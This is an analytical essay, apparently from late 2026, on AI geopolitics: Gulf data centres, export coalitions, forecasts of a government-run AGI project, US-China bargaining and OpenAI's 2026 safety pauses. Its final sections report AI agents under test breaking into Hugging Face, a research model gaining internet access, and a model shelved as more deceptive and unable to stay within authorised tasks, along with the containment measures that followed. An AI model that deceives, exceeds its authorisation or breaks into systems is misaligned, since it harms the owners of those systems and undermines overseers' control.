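Aschenbrenner had warned against building such clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships. He wanted them in the United States or close democratic allies, because a host government could steal the weights of an AGI or seize the data centre when the race became tense. Even the implicit threat of doing so would give that government leverage. American companies' control of the campus reduces the risk of theft but protects much less against seizure, since the buildings and power stations are on Emirati soil.

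At 2 kilowatts a chip, the full 5-gigawatt campus could run about 2.5 million GB300s, equivalent to nearly 6 million H100s. That is about three times the computing power inside China at the end of 2025. But the full campus is only a plan, and its first phase would be a fifth of that size.

In July 2025 Wired published a leaked message in which Amodei told Anthropic employees that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, even though this would probably enrich dictators. He still opposed building large training clusters in the region. The distinction makes sense if the concern is seizure, because a shareholder in Doha cannot take over a data centre in Texas. But a company that depends on a government's money may become reluctant to criticise it, and Anthropic was one of the main advocates of keeping AI out of autocrats' hands.

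By January 2026 Amodei ranked non-democratic countries with large data centres third among those who might misuse AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party and democracies. He worried less about them than about China because they could run powerful models but not develop better ones. In a footnote he accepted that data centres in these countries might help democracies compete with China, especially if companies from democracies controlled them. He thought the data centres posed little risk unless they were very large, but on balance he advised caution where the rule of law was weak. A 5-gigawatt campus is surely very large, so his position was closer to Aschenbrenner's than to that of the deals' supporters.

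The first serious harm came from Iranian attacks, which damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain after American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began in February 2026. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reported that the UAE was now likely to spread the later phases over several sites, and was considering air defences, underground halls and mountain caverns. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Nvidia said its plans for the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

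These attacks show that a state under attack will hit commercial data centres, and that a host country's wars can put American computing at risk even while its government remains loyal. They don't confirm the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction, because Iran was retaliating for air strikes and there is no sign that it feared being left behind by a superintelligence.

### What kind of coalition appeared

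Two broader programmes began in 2025. The first, the American AI Exports Program, came from an order that Trump signed in July. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) described the export as a "full-stack" package of chips, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as healthcare and farming. In April 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose packages. Those it selected might get faster licensing, help from American diplomats and referrals for financing, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. These benefits go mainly to the sellers, and a foreign government that buys a package gains no say in American policy.

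The second, Pax Silica, looks more like an alliance. The State Department leads this set of agreements to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Its members include democracies essential to that chain, such as Japan and South Korea, but membership did not depend on democracy, since Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026.

The US government rewarded countries with access to chips for security cooperation, investment and distance from China, rather than for being democratic. The November 2026 rule imposed new licence requirements on Brazil and Indonesia, which both hold competitive elections, because of the risk of diversion. Four months earlier, the UAE, which has no elected national government, had escaped such requirements.

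Some supporters expect values to follow the technology, including the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump. Its paper *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that American standards for using AI will spread along with American products. That might happen where a company can refuse certain uses of its model. But a government that owns its chips can run an open-weight model on them for surveillance, and no American company could refuse that use.

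Whether this counts against the democratic-lead strategy depends on the coalition's purpose. If it is to keep AI computing power from China, a reliable autocracy may be more useful than a democracy with lax customs inspections. But Amodei's aim was to prevent AI-powered dictatorship, and the deals strengthen some of the governments he was worried about. By June 2026 he wanted coalition members to renounce AI-powered repression, which none of the published terms of the Gulf deals required. The US government shared the benefits of AI much as he had recommended, but without the condition that was meant to ensure that sharing them was good for democracy.

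### Allies' access to frontier models

Sharing chips does not guarantee access to the best models. Close allies could generally buy American chips without a licence, and their companies could pay to use most frontier models over the internet. But the developers and the US government could change the terms of that access. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected users, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. No public agreement appears to promise any ally continued access to frontier models in such a case.

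In July 2025 Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote that foreign governments were already anxious about depending on American cloud companies and feared that Washington would use AI for leverage, as it had used trade. He saw a tension between calling publicly for American "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. The withdrawn draft of February 2026, which would have required allies to invest in American data centres before buying many chips, must have added to that anxiety.

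An ally that cannot count on American models has good reason to keep an alternative. Open-weight models are the easiest to keep, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a government has already downloaded. In the summer of 2026, the best open-weight model was Chinese.

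## Forecasts of a government-run AGI project

The US government can cut allies off from frontier models because it already has some power over the American companies that make them. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected the government to gain far more power over these companies. He predicted "some form of government AGI project", which he called The Project, by 2027 or 2028. He said he was mainly describing what would happen whether people liked it or not, though he also thought such a project was the only sane option.

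### What Aschenbrenner and a congressional commission wanted

Aschenbrenner made four predictions that outsiders can check. He predicted that the government would take charge of developing AGI and that the leading laboratories would merge, at least nominally by choice. He also expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and the core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and work in a SCIF, a facility built for handling secret information.

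He left the Project's legal form open. It did not have to mean nationalisation, and the companies might deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He suggested a joint venture between AI laboratories, cloud companies and the government. This flexibility makes the first prediction hard to prove wrong, because the Pentagon already buys AI from private companies under contract. His predictions of a merger, trillions of dollars in spending and a secure site are better tests.

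Aschenbrenner argued that the government would step in because of the risk of Chinese theft, because no chief executive should command something as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal, and because competing laboratories would struggle to slow down together when safety required it.

He expected officials to react late and then very fast, as they had reacted to Covid in early 2020, when Congress went from near indifference to spending more than 10% of GDP within weeks. He thought the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, perhaps because an AI system had hacked critical infrastructure by itself or because Chinese spies had been discovered inside the laboratories.

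Five months after his essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended something similar. Its annual report, published on 19 November 2024, contained 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the top one was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The commission wanted the Pentagon to make the project a national priority.

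The US-China commission said little about how its proposed AGI programme would work. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the programme would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had largely left this to the executive branch. Congress does not appear to have created such a programme by early December 2026. The efforts people most often compare to one are Stargate and the Genesis Mission.

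### Stargate

In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, announced Stargate, a joint venture that would invest $500 billion in American AI data centres over four years. OpenAI also used the name for sites that it and Oracle were apparently building outside the joint venture, without SoftBank, according to Heise's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*.

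Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) listed seven American sites in April 2026. Oracle was to own the computing hardware at five of them and SoftBank at the other two, and all seven would serve OpenAI. The US government was not among the owners.

The partners' plans grew quickly. By September 2025 they had announced more than $400 billion of investment over three years and nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). As of April 2026, the seven sites were due to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, enough to run the equivalent of 20 million H100s. But only the Abilene, Texas, site was running, at about 0.3 gigawatts according to Epoch AI's corrected estimate.

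Abilene has since filled up. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* put it at just over a million H100-equivalents on 1 November 2026, about a twentieth of the planned total. It estimated the site's capital cost at $31.2 billion, about 6% of the $500 billion. The partners' total spending must be higher, because they have also been paying for construction elsewhere, but they do not appear to have published a figure. The New Mexico site was still being built in September, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. The first building at a site in Milam County, Texas, was due in October and may have opened since.

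OpenAI and its partners have changed these plans for their own commercial reasons. OpenAI dropped a large expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft took the site next door. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The campus is bigger than the seven earlier sites combined, but it is unclear whether OpenAI counts it as part of Stargate. Nvidia agreed to back the financing for the first half of the campus, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*.

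Stargate supports Aschenbrenner's forecast of the scale of construction, but it counts somewhat against his forecast of The Project, a government-run AGI effort, because he expected Congress to pay for much of the construction. Each campus that private investors finance gives Congress less reason to do so.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), does not mention AGI. It directs the Energy Department to build a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories, and to use it on at least 20 scientific and technical challenges. The goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

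The department's announcements describe this work as "Super Intelligence" for science. In September 2026 another executive order directed federal agencies to use that term for AI in general. The term does not refer here to the vastly superhuman systems that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

The order launching the Genesis Mission provided no new money. Most of the funding has come from the Energy Department's regular budget, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by IFP, a Washington think tank. A 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian research and $115 million for the agency responsible for nuclear weapons. For 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office that would support the mission. Both chambers of Congress rejected that request, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need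 for more funding*. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million, but Congress had not passed a final budget by late November.

Wilkinson reported larger sums from other sources, with around 15 federal agencies committing more than $5 billion and companies pledging $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. Even if none of these sums overlap, the total is about $8 billion, less than 1% of $1 trillion. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, told Wilkinson that funding was holding it back. Zhang (2026) wrote in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil also rejected reports that his office was diverting other research money to the mission.

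The Genesis Mission's partners include all 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories and about 70 outside organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. The AI companies provide the government with computing power and access to their models but still compete with one another, whereas Aschenbrenner expected them to merge into a government effort.

The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions and a new supercomputer, Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The department says the largest award, $60 million over three years, is for using AI to build and run nuclear plants more cheaply. Another project is meant to simulate up to a billion electric-grid scenarios in a day. These figures mostly measure activity rather than discoveries, as expected after one year.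 IFP's more basic criticism was that Genesis had 26 goals, whereas the Manhattan Project had one. The department has since raised the number to 33.

| | Aschenbrenner's Project | Stargate | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Trillions of dollars from Congress | $500 billion promised by private companies and investors | Existing federal budgets, plus $2.5 billion pledged by companies |
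| Command | The US government, through merged laboratories | OpenAI and its commercial partners | The Energy Department, with general leadership from the president's science adviser |
| Secrecy | Researchers isolated in secure facilities under constant monitoring | Ordinary company secrecy | Vetted users and protection for classified data, but also university partners and some openly published work |
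| Ownership of models | Military uses reserved for the government, civilian uses left to companies later | OpenAI keeps its models | Companies keep theirs, and the department publishes the weights of some of its own |
| Stated aim | Superintelligence before China | Computing power for OpenAI | Twice the scientific productivity within a decade |

Neither Stargate nor Genesis matches The Project, the government-run AGI effort that Aschenbrenner described. Stargate is large enough, but the government does not control it. Genesis is a government programme with far too little money and a different aim. Congress could enlarge it, but would also have to redirect it towards AGI before it resembled The Project.

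### Federal power over private laboratories in 2026

The government's power over AI companies grew in 2026. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a $200 million contract, and Claude was the first AI model authorised on classified networks, according to Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026). Early in the year, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

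This dispute is mixed evidence for the forecast. The government was willing to punish a leading laboratory for setting conditions on military use. But the Pentagon needed a private company's consent, which it would not have needed if it had been running the laboratory. The label also pushed Anthropic away from defence work, whereas The Project would have brought it into that work.

The Commerce Department went further with its order of 12 June, which kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market until 1 July. It did so without a new law, without buying the company and without putting anyone in a secure facility. The order is the clearest sign from 2026 that a laboratory could no longer count on deciding for itself when to offer a model.

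In the same month, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. But OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and an analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the system, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much pressure officials apply.

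The White House Accord of 29 September added voluntary commitments, which companies signed with Trump. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline has passed, so it is too early to say whether the companies will comply or how strict the auditors will be.

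Aschenbrenner cited the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 as a model for how they might "voluntarily" agree to merge, and his quotation marks implied that they would have little choice. The Accord came about in a similar way, but the companies agreed only to inspections.

In terms of his comparison with Boeing, Aschenbrenner predicted something like the government commissioning bombers from the company, and most of what happened in 2026 was closer to the government grounding Boeing's airliners. He thought regulation might be enough if AI developed more slowly, but not during an intelligence explosion, when officials would have to make life-or-death decisions every week on poor information. The government has so far chosen regulation, which counts against his account of how officials would behave but doesn't show that regulation will be adequate.

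Officials who test models before release and can block them will also learn a lot about how the laboratories work. If the officials later decide to take them over, they will be better prepared than in 2024. Growing regulation could therefore lead to The Project or make it unnecessary, and the events of 2026 fit both possibilities.

### What the scorecards are worth

Dubach compared the forecasts in *Situational Awareness* with evidence up to 21 May 2026. He found that most of its forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but most of the political developments it predicted had not happened or had gone into reverse. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies had formed to develop AGI. He called the political verdict provisional because some of the deadlines were still years away.

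Dubach's explanation is that steady trends in chips and power use are easier to predict than political decisions, which depend on elections, changes of personnel and bargaining. This is plausible and fits the comparison with Stargate and Genesis well. But he chose which predictions to grade and scored them without a fixed rule. He also treated The Project largely as nationalisation, although Aschenbrenner had said it need not be, so the forecast may be more accurate than he makes it look. His evidence ends three weeks before the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its models.

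Two other scorecards appeared on an online forum. Claude wrote most of the analysis in the first, from March 2026, and Google's Gemini criticised the drafts in two rounds. The person who posted it supplied the prompts and the framing. Using an AI model made it possible to check many claims quickly, but the scorecard neglected the rivalry between the United States and China, which is central to the essay. Readers soon pointed this out, and the poster added a section on it. Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies that The Project would absorb, which is a reason to check Claude's grades on this subject against other evidence.

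The second scorecard, from the middle of 2026, rated three predictions as on track, one as wrong and two as open, including the government project. It left two more for later. The scorecard's author explained in advance what evidence would change each grade, which makes it harder to change the standards later. But the author relied heavily on Claude for research and drafting, and drew on the March scorecard, so the two scorecards are not independent.

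The graders agree that the government project did not exist when they wrote and that its forecast deadline had not passed. Neither Dubach nor the second scorecard estimates how likely the project is to begin in time, though a careful grade would need such an estimate, made before the outcome was known.

### What could still happen by the end of 2028

Aschenbrenner's deadline is about two years away, so it is too early to judge his forecasts of the government project, the merger, the trillions of dollars in spending and the move to secure facilities. His predictions of an intelligence explosion under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030 have later deadlines.

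The lack of a government-run AGI project in December 2026 is only moderate evidence that there won't be one by the end of 2028. By his account, the Manhattan Project began after more than two years of delay. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials set up a committee that achieved little, and the full-scale effort started only in December 1941. A secret AGI project could also exist already, since even the vice president did not know about the atomic bomb. But a merger of the best-known AI companies or trillions of dollars in public spending would be very hard to hide.

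The Abilene site took more than two years to build, so a government that broke ground on a similar one in early 2027 would have little time to finish it before the deadline. Taking over or renting data centres that companies have already built would be faster. The forecast requires only that the project be under way by the deadline, so an emergency law and a set of contracts could be enough.

Aschenbrenner's account also depends on a shock. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which had changed Amodei's mind about regulation, was at least one candidate in 2026. It was close to the kind of demonstration Aschenbrenner expected to alarm Washington, but no government project followed. A worse shock might have a different effect, especially if it showed that inspections and temporary bans had failed. The most direct test would be the discovery that China had stolen a leading model's weights,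 which Aschenbrenner thought was fairly likely to set off The Project.

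## Whether the lead was used for safety or bargaining

Aschenbrenner thought a lead would let the United States bargain with China from strength and slow down when safety required it. Amodei also wanted to bargain from strength. A lead gives *leverage* if the other side makes a concession because of it. China might concede something because it fears American models or wants access to them, or because it wants chips that Washington is holding back. The chips are a separate advantage, because a government could bargain with scarce chips even if its models were no better than its rival's.

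### The trade deals of 2025

American and Chinese negotiators met repeatedly in 2025, mainly about tariffs. In April both governments raised their tariffs above 100%, and China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and missiles. In Geneva in May, each side cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points. The United States soon complained that the minerals were not arriving, and it stopped the leading suppliers of chip-design software from selling to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up its mineral exports, and by early July the United States had lifted the software ban.

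Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July that the administration had included renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in the same deal on rare-earth magnets. This is the clearest case of withheld chips working as leverage. But in return China only resumed supplying minerals it had exported freely until April, and it made no concession on AI.

On 30 September the Commerce Department published the *affiliates rule*. Until then, the Entity List had covered the companies it named but not their separately incorporated subsidiaries, so a listed chipmaker could order equipment through a subsidiary. The new rule would extend the list's licence requirements to any company at least half owned by listed companies, counting their stakes together, so two listed companies with 30% each would be enough.

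Nine days later China announced much wider mineral controls. President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed a truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, as Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025) reported, and cut its tariffs by ten points. The rule had been in force for about six weeks. China suspended its October controls for a year and promised to buy soybeans. Each government had mostly given up a threat it had just made, so the truce returned them roughly to where they had been in early September.

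In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The published terms gave the US government 25% of the sales but required nothing of the Chinese government, although the deal was an obvious chance to ask for something in return.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was mostly about trade. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), China approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft, agreed to buy at least $17 billion of farm products a year until 2028, and promised to address American concerns about rare earths. The fact sheet does not mention AI or chips. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned technological competition. *Predictability Without Breakthrough*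 (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, found that the visit produced few major new deals.

Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI safety. Specialists in a Stanford forum, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, were unsure how promising the new channels for dialogue were. In July, five people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the AI talks would take place in September, according to AsiaOne's *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), but no terms emerged in July. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials thought the talks would be useful even without concessions, because Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

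The September talks were part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Discussing AI alongside tariffs made it easier to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other, though neither government announced such an exchange.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of results, includes tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, a regular AI dialogue, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. It does not mention chips, limits to AI models, or distillation. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that China had dismissed the American accusations two weeks earlier. CBS News' *Trump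 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

The suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it only until 10 January 2027. China responded by extending its suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It also postponed a near-ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to People's Daily's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). These short extensions suggest that both governments wanted to remain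 able to threaten each other with the controls.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A fourth meeting was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

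| Meeting | What the United States gave | What China gave | What seems to have produced the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva and London, May and June 2025 | Lower tariffs, chip-design software and then H20s | Lower tariffs and faster mineral exports | Tariffs, minerals and access to chip technology |
| Busan, October 2025 | Lower tariffs and a year without the affiliates rule | A year without its new mineral controls, and soybean purchases | Tariffs, minerals and the threat of wider export controls |
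| Beijing, May 2026 | No announced concession on AI or chips | Aircraft and farm purchases, and a promise on rare earths | Trade |
| Washington, September 2026 | Tariff cuts and two more months without the affiliates rule | Tariff cuts and two more months without some of its export controls | Trade, and a shared interest in handling AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military actions, by Bessent's account | The same | A shared interest in avoiding accidents |

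### What the two governments agreed about AI

The incident channel is the most practical result. AI agents can cause serious damage without anyone ordering it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and a quick call could have prevented retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that when the two governments announced the channel, nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

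Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government appears to have published any by early December.

Bessent described the military agreement in two ways. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called for human control of AI, but does not present it as an agreed term or mention military uses of AI. Without a published text, outsiders cannot tell what either military has promised.

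China had already accepted much of this. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control, and in November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement may extend that principle to conventional weapons, but it is weak evidence of leverage because Xi was asking for something similar.

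Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, which included safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI, was much more demanding than the announced agreements. None of them restricts the training of dangerous models, keeps their weights away from terrorists or lets one country inspect the other's data centres.

International declarations have not set these terms either. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023. In February 2025 China signed the statement of an AI summit in Paris, while the United States and Britain refused. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries did, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*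 (2026). Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States did not join its allies in even these modest promises, which suggests it was not leading a coalition that could set terms for China.

### Better models or withheld chips

American models worried at least one senior Chinese official. Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could make software weaknesses easier to find and exploit, ABC News reported. This fear could give the United States leverage, and it may help explain why China wanted an incident channel. But the channel protects both countries. Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, so Washington had the same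 reason to want it.

Fear can also make a government compete harder. Chinese leaders have called for faster AI development and technological self-reliance, and Chen's warning would be at least as good a reason for that policy as for concessions.

Chip sales were more useful for bargaining in 2025 than in 2026. Washington could offer the H20 because Chinese companies had been buying billions of dollars' worth of it. By 2026, an offer to sell more chips gave Washington little leverage because Beijing was discouraging purchases of the H200, and Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders".

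The Shenzhen agreement does not seem to have depended on chips. Four days before the meeting, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced new limits on renting American computing abroad. Xi met Trump anyway and, if Bessent is right, agreed to the military terms. American officials may have privately offered something else, but judging by the public record, both governments seem to have already wanted the agreement.

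The United States still withholds technology that China would probably value more than H200s, such as Nvidia's newest chips, high-bandwidth memory and the best chipmaking machines. It could offer these in negotiations, but every sale would help Chinese laboratories catch up. China's control of rare earths also limits what the United States can demand, because manufacturers cut off from them can run out of magnets within weeks, while a chip shortage may take years to affect the quality of AI models.

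### Why the lead brought so few concessions

One explanation is that the lead was too small. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press in September that the gap between American and Chinese models was "narrow and fragile". Aschenbrenner expected China to accept a deal only once an American win was clear, and a lead of about half a year does not make it clear. But some experts had put the lead at three years or more in October 2022, according to Chow, and that did not bring a Chinese concession on AI either. That earlier lead is a poor test of the explanation, though, because Beijing had far less to fear from the models of 2022.

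Another possibility is that the US government never tried to use its lead. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A president who does not want limits on American models is unlikely to press China to limit Chinese ones. Bessent similarly called the lead the best defence against Chinese models, treating it as something to keep rather than bargain with. Officials may have made stronger demands in private and failed, but there is no public evidence that they did.

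The record of 2025 fits a third account, in which Washington traded its control over chip technology for other things it wanted. It exchanged H20 sales for magnets, the affiliates rule for minerals, and H200 sales for money. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington-based consultancy, said the United States and China might start talks with farm products because AI and chip controls were more contentious.

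Aschenbrenner and Amodei expected China to come to terms only once it was clearly losing or isolated, and by December 2026 it was neither. That is a fair defence of both forecasts, but it becomes less convincing each time the decisive moment is moved later. Aschenbrenner expected the United States to have superintelligence by 2030. If it does, with a clear lead, and China still refuses a deal, his forecast will have failed.

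For 2025, the trade explanation is strongest, because Lutnick openly linked the chips to the magnets. For 2026, there is better evidence that the United States asked for little. A longer lead might have helped, but nobody can tell how China would have answered a demand that the United States does not appear to have made.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The best evidence on whether American laboratories used their lead for safety comes from OpenAI. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. By November it was running frontier training without a live internet connection and using its strongest models to test the barriers around that training. A central system could stop a job's output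 within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

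These precautions used up little of the lead over China. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly an eighth of a seven-month lead. Scores on Epoch AI's index usually rise 14 points a year, so a complete stop of that length would lose about one point, and Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead of Kimi K3 in November. The actual loss was probably smaller, since the August pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. Aschenbrenner had imagined a pause of perhaps six months, about seven times as long.

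### Whether the lead over China made them possible

Both pauses followed OpenAI's own accidents. The August pause came a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the September pause followed the research model's access to the internet. The lead over China looked unusually small by then, because Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 in July. This timing seems to count against the idea that a comfortable lead was what allowed OpenAI to be careful.

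OpenAI's closest competitor was Anthropic, another American company. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on Epoch AI's index before GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. In the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader with a rival close behind has little room for safety, however far back the third team is. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had no safe lead over Anthropic, so it must have had reasons for caution that the racing model leaves out.

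Some of those reasons are easy to guess. A company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The suit came too late to cause the pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers could presumably see the risk earlier. Businesses are also unlikely to trust an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. In June the Commerce Department had shown that it could force a company to withdraw its models. OpenAI would have faced all these pressures even if Chinese laboratories had been level with it.

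The lead may still have made it easier to pause. If a Chinese company had been ahead, OpenAI's executives or the US government might have decided that stopping was too risky. Pauses of a few weeks are also weak evidence of whether anyone would accept a six-month pause with a seven-month lead.

An American competitor can also quickly use up the time that a lead over China provides. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected users, but OpenAI released a public model with a similar score 16 days later, long before any Chinese laboratory was likely to match it.

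A longer pause would therefore require American laboratories to stop together, which raises legal problems. Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

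The government could remove that obstacle, but it would first have to want a slowdown, and Trump was reluctant even to add guardrails.
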